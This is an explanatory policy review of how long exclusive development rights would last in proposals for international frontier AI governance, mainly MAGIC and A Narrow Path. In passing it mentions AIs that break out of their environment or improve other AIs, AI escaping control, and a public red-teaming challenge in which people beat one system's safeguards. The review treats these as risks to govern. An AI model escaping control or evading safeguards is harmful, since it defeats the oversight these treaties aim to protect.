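# How Long Exclusivity Lasts in Proposals for International Frontier AI Development

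## What an exclusive right to develop AI is, and how it can end

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published several plans for bringing the most advanced AI development under international control. Some would give exclusivity to one body, such as a shared laboratory or consortium, so that no company or government outside it may develop AI above a stated limit. Others contain a general prohibition, which exempts no developer. Exclusivity has a precedent in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an Atomic Development Authority a monopoly over nuclear activities. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes a similar proposal by the researcher Daniel Dewey for a joint AI project, which Dewey thought might be politically intractable.

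A state that signs away the right to build a technology will want to know when it gets that right back. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that some people see the lack of an agreed answer as a barrier to any agreement.

### What the limit measures

These plans use several terms for the systems they are meant to control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Frontier AI is the loosest term and usually means the most capable models at the time, so the models it covers keep changing. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival definitions based on capability relative to today's best models, potential for severe harm, or training computation, along with one account that calls the term hype, and finds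 no agreement among them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability alone and expects the boundary to move with the technology. That definition is reasonable for a research report, but an inspector would struggle to apply it in a data centre.

So most plans instead limit an input, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes data. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is a limit on this total, above which training is forbidden or needs permission.

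Almost everyone treats computation as a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Computation tends to rise with capability, and it is easier to monitor because it needs specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain.

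Laws and proposals set the threshold at different levels. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). International proposals generally set the threshold lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

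Limits on AI development can also be based on measures other than computation. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), replying for the rival laboratory Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Pachocki's scheme gives no developer an exclusive right, but it sets a condition for passing each limit, which many treaty proposals don't.

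### From a threshold to a monopoly

A hypothetical treaty clause might read, "No Party shall permit training above X", where a Party is a state that has joined the treaty and X is some number of FLOP. This is a general prohibition. Adding "except by the Organisation" would turn it into an exclusive right for the Organisation, and the threshold and the inspectors could stay the same.

Several proposals create an exclusive right by combining compute thresholds. The treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, allows only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP and prohibits everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory's monopoly therefore covers a 250-fold range of training computation. The Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023, would likewise be exempt from a limit that applies to other developers.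 Maas and Villalobos describe the result as "a de facto or an explicit international monopoly".

Scholefield and colleagues considered such an exemption for their conditional AI safety treaty and left it out. Under the treaty, public AI safety institutes would audit models above the threshold, whoever developed them, and states would have to pause any project the institutes judged unacceptably risky. The treaty grants no exclusive right and is a main alternative to proposals that do.

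### Three periods that plans run together

A period of "fifteen years" in a plan with an exclusive developer could be how long outsiders are barred from training above X, how long the Organisation keeps its licence to do so, or how long the treaty lasts.

The licence, the ban on outsiders and the treaty need not end together. If the licence expires while the ban remains, exclusivity becomes a general prohibition on training above X. If the ban ends first, the Organisation continues as one developer among many. If the treaty expires, both the licence and the ban lose their basis in international law, although the national statutes implementing them would remain until legislatures repealed them. A treaty of unlimited duration can also contain an exclusive right that ends after a decade.

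Finke makes a related distinction between relaxation conditions, which raise the limit, and termination conditions, which end the agreement. The distinction matters in one proposal he considers, where Scher and colleagues make a cautious, globally monitored AI project one of the requirements for ending their agreement. Finke assumes that the original limits would still bind everyone outside the project. On that reading, ending the general prohibition would give the project an exclusive right to develop AI, and it would still have to be decided when that right ends.

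### Six ways to write the ending

Published plans handle the length of exclusivity in six ways, and the invented clause can be rewritten to fit each one. In each version, the Parties are the member states and the Council is a panel of experts they appoint.

| Treatment | The clause | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | "For fifteen years no Party shall permit training above X except by the Organisation. The Parties may vote to renew this rule." | The Parties, on renewal only | Exclusivity lapses on the date |
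| Conditional end | "Until the Council finds that others can train such systems safely, no Party shall permit training above X except by the Organisation." | The Council | Exclusivity continues |
| Phased plan | "In Phase One no Party shall permit training above X except by the Organisation. Phase Two begins when the Council certifies the inspection system; Parties may then license others up to 100X." | The Council, at the gate between phases | Phase One continues |
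| Interim arrangement | "No Party shall permit training above X except by the Organisation. The Parties shall replace this rule by 1 January 2035." | The Parties, by negotiation | Unclear, unless the drafters add a default |
| Open-ended | "No Party shall permit training above X except by the Organisation. This rule has unlimited duration." | The Parties, by changing or ending the treaty | Exclusivity continues |
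| Unstated | "No Party shall permit training above X except by the Organisation." | Nobody in particular; general treaty law applies | Exclusivity continues |

Large groups of states often fail to act, so the right-hand column matters as much as the one beside it. If states deadlock, a fixed-term right expires and outsiders are free to develop frontier AI, but under most of the other versions the Organisation keeps its exclusive right.

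A fixed term is the easiest to verify, since only the date needs checking, and it has good precedent. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ran for ten years with an option to extend by up to five. The two governments agreed to the extension only days before the deadline, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. Finke nevertheless rates fixed limits low on accuracy, meaning how well the ending matches whether the danger has passed. Developers who expect no renewal can spend the last years preparing to scale up, and anyone who wants to influence the decision can organise around the date.

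Conditional ends have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. One possible condition is progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope. Finke rates it high on accuracy but low on precedent. None of the treaties in his survey contains criteria that would void the entire treaty once its purpose was met. It's also hard to say what should count as meeting the condition. One option is a test in which well-paid attackers spend a fixed time trying to extract harmful output from a system, and the system passes if they all fail. When researchers opened such a challenge to the public, several people beat one system on all ten test cases within five days.

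It also matters who judges whether a condition has been met. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy a condition regardless of its intent, and other actors may try to keep the restrictions in place after they are no longer needed. Under exclusivity, the Organisation is an obvious candidate to do this. It would also employ many of the people best qualified to sit on the Council.

A phased plan has this problem at every gate, but a mistaken judgement releases only part of what the treaty holds back.

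Finke himself recommends an interim agreement, written for a general limit on training, that would end after five years. In the meantime, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the Parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. Finke adapts the structure of the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose signatories committed to research before settling on binding cuts. In his version, the restrictions come first and the Parties work out the exit later. The agreement appears to expire by default, though Finke leaves open whether the Parties could extend it a second time.

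Open-ended and unstated durations look alike in the table because general treaty law treats them in much the same way. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent. Article 56 bars a state from leaving on its own if the treaty has no exit provision, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, but only if the change was unforeseen, undercuts the basis on which the state consented, and radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks it might qualify if a country outside the agreement came close to overtaking the members.

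Proposals that specify unlimited duration and proposals that never mention duration still need separate labels. Writing "unlimited duration" is a choice. A twenty-page policy paper may omit duration simply because the question had not yet been considered, and it would be unfair to read that omission as a demand for permanent monopoly.

### How exclusivity can end without an ending

Withdrawal is the most abrupt way for an exclusive right to end. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration, but the United States left it in 2002 under a clause allowing exit in extraordinary circumstances. An exclusive right is particularly vulnerable to withdrawal because it would end if even one state with enough chips to train above X left, whatever the treaty still required of the others. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre build so far, so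 that members could respond to a rival outside the agreement. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

The Parties could also end exclusivity by amendment, though this is slower. They could delete "except by the Organisation" or allow a second organisation to develop AI, and neither change would require a sunset clause.

They could also raise X without changing the wording. If X rises beyond what any outsider can afford, the Organisation's privilege covers only work that no one else could have done, and Finke treats a large enough increase as equivalent to terminating the agreement. Whoever sets X therefore has some power over how long exclusivity lasts. In the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a technical body can adjust the thresholds.

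Leaving X where it is doesn't keep things still either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can do after some fifteen months what used to take 10²⁵, and after five years the multiplier is 6⁵, or nearly 7,800. Outsiders would reach capabilities that the threshold once reserved for the Organisation without breaking any rule. (A ban on large runs would probably slow the gains, since researchers need experiments to find them, so 7,800 is better read as a warning than as a forecast.)

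The obvious remedy is to keep lowering X. One treaty draft in the review by Scholefield and colleagues has the parties meet at least once a year to review the figure, and Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would revisit it as often as every couple of months. But there is also pressure to raise X as more models cross it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that regulators using such thresholds must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. Under exclusivity, the same growth would mean that a growing number of developers have the means to train above X but are not allowed to.

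Lowering X also makes cheating easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that inspectors can keep control of known chips even at low thresholds, but that finding hidden ones becomes intractable. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. An exclusive right could therefore remain formally in force for decades after others had secretly begun developing the AI it covers.

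### What existing reviews compare

Reviewers have sorted these proposals in many ways, but seldom by how long the proposed arrangements would last. Maas and Villalobos group 49 proposals for new AI institutions under seven models. They set out each model's functions, examples, proposals and critiques, but have no heading for duration. This may be partly because they found most of the proposals vague about the attributes an institution would need. A companion review, *Advanced AI governance* (Maas 2023), comes closer by listing temporary pauses separately from "(Permanent) moratoria". It also lists a joint project with a monopoly on hazardous AI, but does not record how long the monopoly would last.

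Scholefield and colleagues compare thresholds, safety requirements, types of agreement and supporting processes such as auditing. They mention endings only in passing. For example, their discussion of thresholds includes a conditional end: one framework convention would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

The more technical reviews are about whether a limit could work. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, organise proposals by the metrics that might trigger a pause and the means of enforcing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers which of the necessary mechanisms exist so far. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals on verification and enforcement and exclude papers about institutional design, where one would expect to find a clause on duration.

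Finke writes that the mechanism for weakening or ending an agreement "has received little attention". His paper grades types of exit condition but does not examine each plan, and it is mostly about limits that bind everybody. Finke mentions a single global project as one possible reason to relax those limits, but notes that the project would still have to work out when further restrictions should begin and end.

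## The Multinational AGI Consortium of 2023

In the *Financial Times* in April 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, made one of the year's first widely read calls for a single international laboratory. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-like AI* (2023) summarises his main requests to the industry as more spending on alignment research, more collaboration, and some openness to government oversight. Hogarth also described a thought experiment he called the island. Anyone trying to build "God-like AI", his name for superintelligence, would have to do it in one highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, and every other attempt would be illegal. Systems could leave the island for commercial use only once they were provably safe. This condition applies only to releasing systems, so it would still be illegal for a company to try to build its own after the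 first release.

A month later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could set up a project that "many current efforts become part of", or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Neither option grants exclusivity, and the word "many" leaves room for efforts outside the project. They also expected that any effort above a threshold would need oversight by an international inspectorate, like the one for nuclear energy. They did not say when the yearly limit or the inspections would end. They thought stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

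The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, reached the general public through TIME, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Andrea Miotti, then head of governance and strategy at the AI company Conjecture, wrote in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* that MAGIC would have "exclusivity" in high-risk research and that it would be illegal for others to pursue AGI independently. He specified no end to the ban. MAGIC would share its breakthroughs once it had shown them to be safe. This is the same condition Hogarth set, and it has the same gap.

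Miotti's comparisons suggest that the exclusivity would last. Work on lethal pathogens is either illegal or confined to high-security laboratories, and private citizens may not develop nuclear weapons. Nobody expects either rule to lapse. Yet the reader who shared *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, took it to mean "pausing all frontier AI development except for one organization". A pause implies an eventual end, but Miotti himself used the word only about someone else's open letter.

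People often call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists both Hogarth's essay and the MAGIC paper under that name. The name is a poor guide to exclusivity. CERN has the world's largest collider because colliders cost more than universities and some countries can afford, and no treaty forbids a second one. Its monopoly would end if somebody else paid for a comparable collider, whereas a legal monopoly lasts until somebody decides to end it.

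### A monopoly above 10²⁴ FLOP

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set out the full proposal in a short paper from October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Some other proposals would have inspectors audit a system after its developer has built it. They think that's too late, because a system may become much more capable during training, so somebody has to watch the training itself and be able to abort it. They conclude that this requires one central facility, together with an immediate moratorium on advanced development everywhere else.

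MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs on their territory, and would check one another's compliance. A footnote in the proposal sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and describes it as appropriate given the frontier models of the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at roughly twenty times that amount, so the moratorium would have barred companies from training runs of a size that at least one of them had already completed.

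To make the moratorium "sustainable in the long-term", members would start with cloud companies and then also monitor chips, perhaps through an international register. A worldwide register would suggest a moratorium intended to last more than a year or two. Members would also restrict exports of chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model. They expected that number to grow as investment increased and chips became cheaper.

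Another footnote suggests splitting the limit in two. Runs at or above a lower "Frontier Threshold" would face closer monitoring, reporting requirements and regular audits from national authorities. Runs at or above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be "prohibited by default". The footnote doesn't give a figure for either threshold, though 10²⁴ is presumably the higher one. "By default" suggests that exceptions are possible. MAGIC is the obvious one, and the proposal includes no procedure for a company to apply for another.

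Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the computation limit as algorithms improve, and they never discuss raising it. Lowering it keeps dangerous capabilities under the ban, but it also extends MAGIC's exclusivity to smaller training runs and brings more developers under the ban. They concede that a limit based on computation may stop being viable if advanced models become small and cheap enough. This is the nearest they come to describing how the moratorium might end, and it would end because the limit no longer worked, without anyone having decided that outsiders were ready.

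### An order of work for one laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC build AI as safely as possible, in stages. It would first experiment with the largest existing models, around the level of GPT-4, and look for safer designs that people could interpret and keep within known bounds. Its first goal would be provably safe models that match existing capabilities. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable ones. If it could not prove safety, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs.

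MAGIC would first build narrow scientific tools, such as successors to AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It would then build general-purpose systems if its systems were "deemed to be sufficiently safe". Member states might then deploy the results, and would share the profits.

The plan has stages and a test for moving between them, but every test concerns what MAGIC may build next. If MAGIC completes the first stage and has a model as capable as GPT-4, with a proof of safety, it may try something more ambitious. A company in Toronto still may not train above 10²⁴ FLOP, even with the same proven method. If MAGIC instead fails and stops, the company is still barred and nobody is building, so the arrangement works for the time being as a general prohibition. Even in the final stage, member states deploy MAGIC's general-purpose systems, but nothing in the plan lets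 them make their own.

Hausenloy and colleagues also don't say who would judge the proofs or decide what is "deemed to be sufficiently safe", and they describe no council or voting rule. If MAGIC's own scientists decide, they would be judging their own work. That may be tolerable for decisions about taking the next step inside a secure building, but it would be harder to accept if they had to decide when to give up their monopoly.

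Outsiders might not even learn the methods they would need. Hausenloy and colleagues worry about techniques that get the same capability out of a smaller "black box", meaning a model whose inner workings nobody understands. If these leaked, someone could use them to make the largest existing models much more powerful. So MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives MAGIC a standing reason to withhold knowledge that might qualify others to resume development. Its scientists would also sign non-compete clauses, again with no stated length, to keep them off similar projects after they leave.

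A country outside MAGIC can join it. Hausenloy and colleagues want an early, credible commitment that every nation can take part, and they offer members a share of the benefits. Membership would not bring a place in the laboratory, since they favour broad participation only in the moratorium and want to keep the most advanced research to a narrow group. They mention looser versions, such as a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, or a "compute bank" that people could use remotely under MAGIC's monitoring. Either would let more people take part, presumably on MAGIC's terms, but neither sets a time when they could work without it.

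### Readings the text allows

The word "moratorium" is weak evidence that the ban was meant to be temporary. A moratorium is ordinarily a suspension, but people also use the word for bans they have no plans to lift, and here it appears alongside measures for keeping the ban going.

Hausenloy and colleagues write in their abstract that MAGIC can "lay the groundwork for long-term, safe regulation of advanced AI". This could mean that MAGIC is a transitional body that will give way to ordinary regulation, perhaps with licensed companies training large models again. It could also mean that MAGIC is the first part of the long-term regime and remains in it. The second reading fits the rest of the paper better, because the only political sequence they describe runs from national moratoria to a treaty and ends with MAGIC.

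A companion report for the summit, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), supports this. It includes a draft statement for governments to adopt, in which an institution with an exclusive mandate for critical frontier research is "a long-term solution". Long-term need not mean permanent. The report does set a timetable for getting started, with a second summit six months after the British one and signatures from most of the major AI powers within twelve. After that, the signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss the treaty and possible changes to the moratorium threshold. The threshold is therefore the only provision set for regular review, and the agenda does not include whether MAGIC should remain the only body allowed to exceed it.

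The other phrase that could suggest the ban will lift comes near the end of the MAGIC paper, where the aim is "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". In context, the prohibition is not absolute because MAGIC itself is exempt. The preceding sentence describes a moratorium on "unauthorized models" alongside safety-focused progress inside a single international body. "Unauthorized" could generously be read to mean that outsiders might one day get authorisation, but the paper doesn't specify who would grant it or on what grounds.

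Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. Countries agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and moved to safer substitutes called HFCs. They also cite leaded petrol, which was replaced by unleaded petrol even though the unleaded kind was less competitive at first. If black-box models are like CFCs, the comparison implies a permanent ban on them. MAGIC would invent a safer kind of AI, and its exclusivity would then end for that kind, which everyone would be free to build. This plan would be reasonable, and it would fit their hope that restricting today's methods will give safer designs time to catch up.

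"Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC): A Proposal for International Coordination on AI" does not propose letting everyone use AI designs once they are judged safe. It cites the Montreal Protocol to show that countries have cooperated against a common danger before, and the Protocol gave no single laboratory the sole right to make refrigerants. The HFCs that replaced ozone-depleting refrigerants also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties amended the Protocol to phase them down too. If "safe" AI designs also turned out to be harmful, a decision to let everyone use them would be hard to reverse.

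The TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, is another of their precedents, and it includes a time-limited exclusive right. Members must offer patents that last at least twenty years from filing, after which anyone may normally make the invention. Hausenloy and colleagues could easily have borrowed a similar term for MAGIC, but they cite TRIPS only for helping poorer countries to obtain and produce medicines.

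The best support for a conditional end to MAGIC's exclusivity comes from another paper by Miotti, who helped write the MAGIC proposal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) describes the proposal as restricting godlike AI "until experts and policymakers are confident that these can be safely developed and deployed". This is good evidence of what Miotti had in mind, but it doesn't settle who may develop the systems after that. *Taking control* contains a similar condition, under which MAGIC's researchers and world leaders may go ahead once they have "compelling affirmative evidence" that they can build powerful systems safely. That version would still allow only MAGIC to develop them.

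The MAGIC paper does not state how long exclusivity would last. It gives no end date, no review of the exclusive right and no condition under which outsiders may resume. Calling the duration "open-ended" would go too far, because Hausenloy and colleagues want a moratorium that can last but never write that it should last indefinitely. Calling it a "conditional end" would require borrowing a sentence from another paper and choosing the reading that favours outsiders. The omission may reflect the paper's scope, since it explicitly leaves aside political feasibility and the specific rules needed to enforce a ban, and offers MAGIC as "one positive vision of the future". Miotti was more definite in *A Narrow Path*, a later plan from the campaign group ControlAI that seeks a solution lasting "at least 20 years".

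Even an innocent omission would matter to a government asked to sign, because MAGIC would keep its monopoly if the treaty repeated the paper's terms and nobody acted.

### The treaty that exempts nobody

In 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil also turned the compute limit into a draft treaty, without the exemption for MAGIC. Under Article II, each state would prohibit the development, possession and use of any civilian or military system above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would regulate those above 10²¹. The parties would negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would enforce the treaty, study how to control very powerful AI, and adjust the thresholds.

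Article VI of the draft treaty allows the agency to lift the moratorium threshold once it has strong evidence that "they are able to safely build and deploy" AGI and superintelligence. If the agency does nothing, the prohibition continues. It is unclear whether "they" means the agency or the states. The agency would not exist when the treaty took effect, and if the negotiations to create it failed, the parties could lift the threshold only by amending the treaty. Article II also bans AGI and superintelligence outright, whatever computation they take, but Article VI provides only for lifting the threshold, probably because of an oversight. Read literally, the treaty would then let a state train models of any size as long as none of them turned out to be AGI.

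*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Wasil posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, has no expiry date. It allows a country to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

One reader of the draft noticed that MAGIC was missing and argued for leaving it out. The reader said that a compute cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that an AI that escapes control is equally dangerous whether a company, an army or an international consortium built it. On the reader's account, if the threshold is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects, and if it is high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, it is dangerous for MAGIC too. The reader also argued that people can accept a limit that applies to everyone, but won't accept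 being told that crossing it is too dangerous for them and fine for somebody more responsible.

The MAGIC papers contain a partial reply. MAGIC would match existing systems before going beyond them, and it would stop if it could not prove safety. With no competitors, it would have no reason to cut corners, and much of the danger that Miotti and Wasil describe comes from companies racing one another. This is a good answer to the concern that MAGIC would be reckless, but it is a weaker answer to the concern that it would not know how to make a system safe. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there was little empirical evidence for safer architectures, and Miotti and Wasil write that experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Even a careful laboratory could therefore build an unsafe system because it did not know how to recognise a safe one.

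The treaty's exit clause gives a better defence of the exemption. It requires the agency to find compelling evidence that superintelligence can be built safely, but Article II forbids anyone to build systems even just above the threshold. Theory and small models might provide that evidence. If they don't, the condition can never be met unless somebody is allowed to run larger experiments, and one secure laboratory is a less frightening candidate than ten companies.

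The need for experiments would justify exclusivity only until MAGIC had proved that a method worked. But Hausenloy and colleagues have other reasons for keeping the work in one place, including the risks of theft and misuse, and they point out that malicious people could make even a system with safety measures a threat. Proving a design safe to run would not show that it was safe to let everyone build it. The proposal lacks the second test, for misuse and security, that it would need to determine when outsiders could resume work.

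## A Narrow Path and its twenty years

Miotti had founded ControlAI and was running it when the group published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, a year after the MAGIC paper. Like the earlier paper, the plan gives one international laboratory exclusive privileges, but it starts with national laws and creates the laboratory later. ControlAI wanted a response to the risk of extinction that would work for "at least 20 years", a figure people often mistake for the length of a ban.

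### Phase 0 and the limits on everyone

Phase 0, which ControlAI labels Safety, is a set of laws and institutions that countries would adopt at once. Miotti explained them in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview from the same month. Governments would forbid AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of the environment they run in, and "unbounded" AIs, whose developers can't show beforehand what the system will be unable to do. AlphaFold passes the last test fairly easily because it produces only protein structures. A general chatbot might also pass if its developer could demonstrate that it would never help with a biological weapon, for example. Miotti thinks the other safeguards depend on the first two rules, since a system that can rebuild itself or leave its server can get around the law's other requirements.

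The rule against AIs improving AIs covers only what ControlAI calls found systems, meaning programs found by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. This exempts ordinary software but, as one early reader of the plan objected, still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI product. Miotti's clear example of a violation was GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5, and he acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI already used their current models to speed up the engineers building the next ones. Phase 0 would therefore have interrupted work that companies were doing in 2024.

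National regulators, independent of politicians, would enforce all this and license large models. They could halt a training run, revoke a licence or prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

Licensing depends on compute thresholds, and ControlAI gave figures for them in its later proposals. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, would require developers to have a licence to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also require a licence for any data centre that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly the capacity of a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips. The data centre limit helps enforce the training limit. Miotti borrows the idea of breakout time from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a cheating state would need to make a bomb. A data centre at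 the 10¹⁷ limit would have to run at full capacity for 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors could use that time to find it.

That calculation holds only while 10²⁵ FLOP marks the start of danger. Even if algorithms improved much more slowly than they recently have, they would make a fixed threshold ineffective well before the twenty years were up. Miotti therefore proposes that governments also test AIs on the same tasks as human remote workers. A model that did better than the humans would count as having crossed the threshold, however little computation its developer had used. ControlAI would also let a board of experts reset the thresholds, without restricting whether they go up or down.

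### Phases that accumulate

Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undermining the national measures. One, which Miotti calls the International AI Safety Commission, is an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would track the world's computing power and check that each country was enforcing the safety conditions. Countries would also monitor one another. The other institution is the joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Phase 2, Flourishing, is a scientific programme for "transformative AI under human control", by which ControlAI means very powerful tools that stop short of superintelligence.

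Each phase of *A Narrow Path* adds to the one before, whereas in many phased plans the rules loosen from one phase to the next. Phase 1 is meant to keep the Phase 0 measures in place. According to the published summary, Phase 2 begins once the world has prevented rogue superintelligence and has a stable international system. These conditions describe a good situation, but the summary names nobody to certify that the world has reached it. A state that believed Phase 2 had begun could not point to any freedom it had gained as a result. The summary does not mention review or withdrawal, and Miotti did not raise them in the interview.

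### The band reserved for GUARD

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that GUARD would carry out some of the riskiest and potentially most beneficial AI development, with the level of security that governments use for national secrets. It could do "more advanced AI research" than private companies would be allowed to. This would give GUARD a narrower kind of exclusivity than MAGIC's.

GUARD's exclusive range would start at the limit of what licensed companies may do and apparently end at superintelligence, because Miotti presented GUARD as a way to stop countries from crossing that line on their own, deliberately or by accident. The Joint AI Safety Laboratory in Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would have a similar exclusive range. Bilge gave both limits in FLOP, but Miotti described GUARD's only in words, so it is hard to say how much outsiders would lose. They may lose less than they would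 under MAGIC, because Miotti expected AI to automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence, and companies could do at least some of that work below GUARD's range.

Member states would receive GUARD's results once it had proved them safe. The interviewer asked whether Nigeria could count on that when deciding whether to sign, given that a real advance can usually do harm as well as good. Miotti conceded much of the point. A more powerful successor to AlphaFold might be perfectly controllable and still help somebody design a new pathogen, so GUARD might release some results only to member governments. Nigeria would be allowed to use certain systems but not to build them.

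### What the twenty years measure

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* predicts that if countries carry out its Phase 0 measures correctly, nobody should be able to develop superintelligence "for the next 20 years". This is a claim about how well the measures would work, and it does not set a date for ending them.

In the interview, Miotti called the twenty-year figure "a forcing function" to make the planners check their own work. Policy people tend to propose measures that might help somewhat. The figure requires them to ask whether the whole package, fully in place, would stop superintelligence for two decades. Miotti compared this exercise to proving something in mathematics. He chose twenty years because governments are slow and people underestimate how long things take. He thought building new international institutions and a new science might take less time if everyone hurried, but some people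 he knew considered twenty years too few.

The twenty-year figure sets both how strong the measures must be and how much time they should provide. The required strength is demanding because ControlAI estimated that superintelligence could arrive within three to fifteen years, so the measures would have to hold for five to seventeen years after somebody would otherwise have built it.

Some commentators nevertheless call Phase 0 a twenty-year moratorium, which would be a fixed term. If the figure is a term, the prohibition lapses after twenty years unless governments renew it. If it is a target, the laws stay in force, though ControlAI's prediction about them covers only the first twenty years. The readings would also differ if researchers learned to control very powerful AI in year twelve. A fixed term would still have eight years left, whereas a target would give no reason to wait.

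The text of A Narrow Path suggests that twenty years is a target rather than a fixed term. A fixed term would need a starting event, such as the day a treaty takes effect, but "the next 20 years" runs to 2044 whether or not anyone has passed a law. Phase 1 also aims for an oversight system that "does not collapse over time", without specifying a number of years. It would be odd to build a lasting inspectorate around a prohibition that was due to expire. Miotti also agreed when the interviewer suggested that superintelligence should wait for as long as the problems take to solve, with twenty years as something for people to rally around.

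The prohibition may have a condition for ending, since Miotti also said in that exchange that nobody can risk developing superintelligence "until we know how to control it". But the phase in which humanity would learn this aims at transformative AI and explicitly excludes superintelligence, so the prohibition has no scheduled end even if everything succeeds. Other campaigners give a number of years for reaching superintelligence, not for prohibiting it. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the 2026 essay AI 2040, wants to spread its development over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

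### Whether Phase 2 opens the band

MAGIC gave outsiders no way to show that they were ready, but Phase 2 could. Miotti complains that AI has no equivalent of the thermometer. With a proper measurement science, regulators could find the level at which an AI can overpower people, subtract a safety margin as engineers do for bridges, and set the limit there.

The other half of Phase 2 is a method for specifying what a system must never do and proving, at least for its core parts, that it won't. Programmers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software, though it is expensive. A company that could measure its planned system and prove the important limits on its behaviour would have a strong case for entering GUARD's band.

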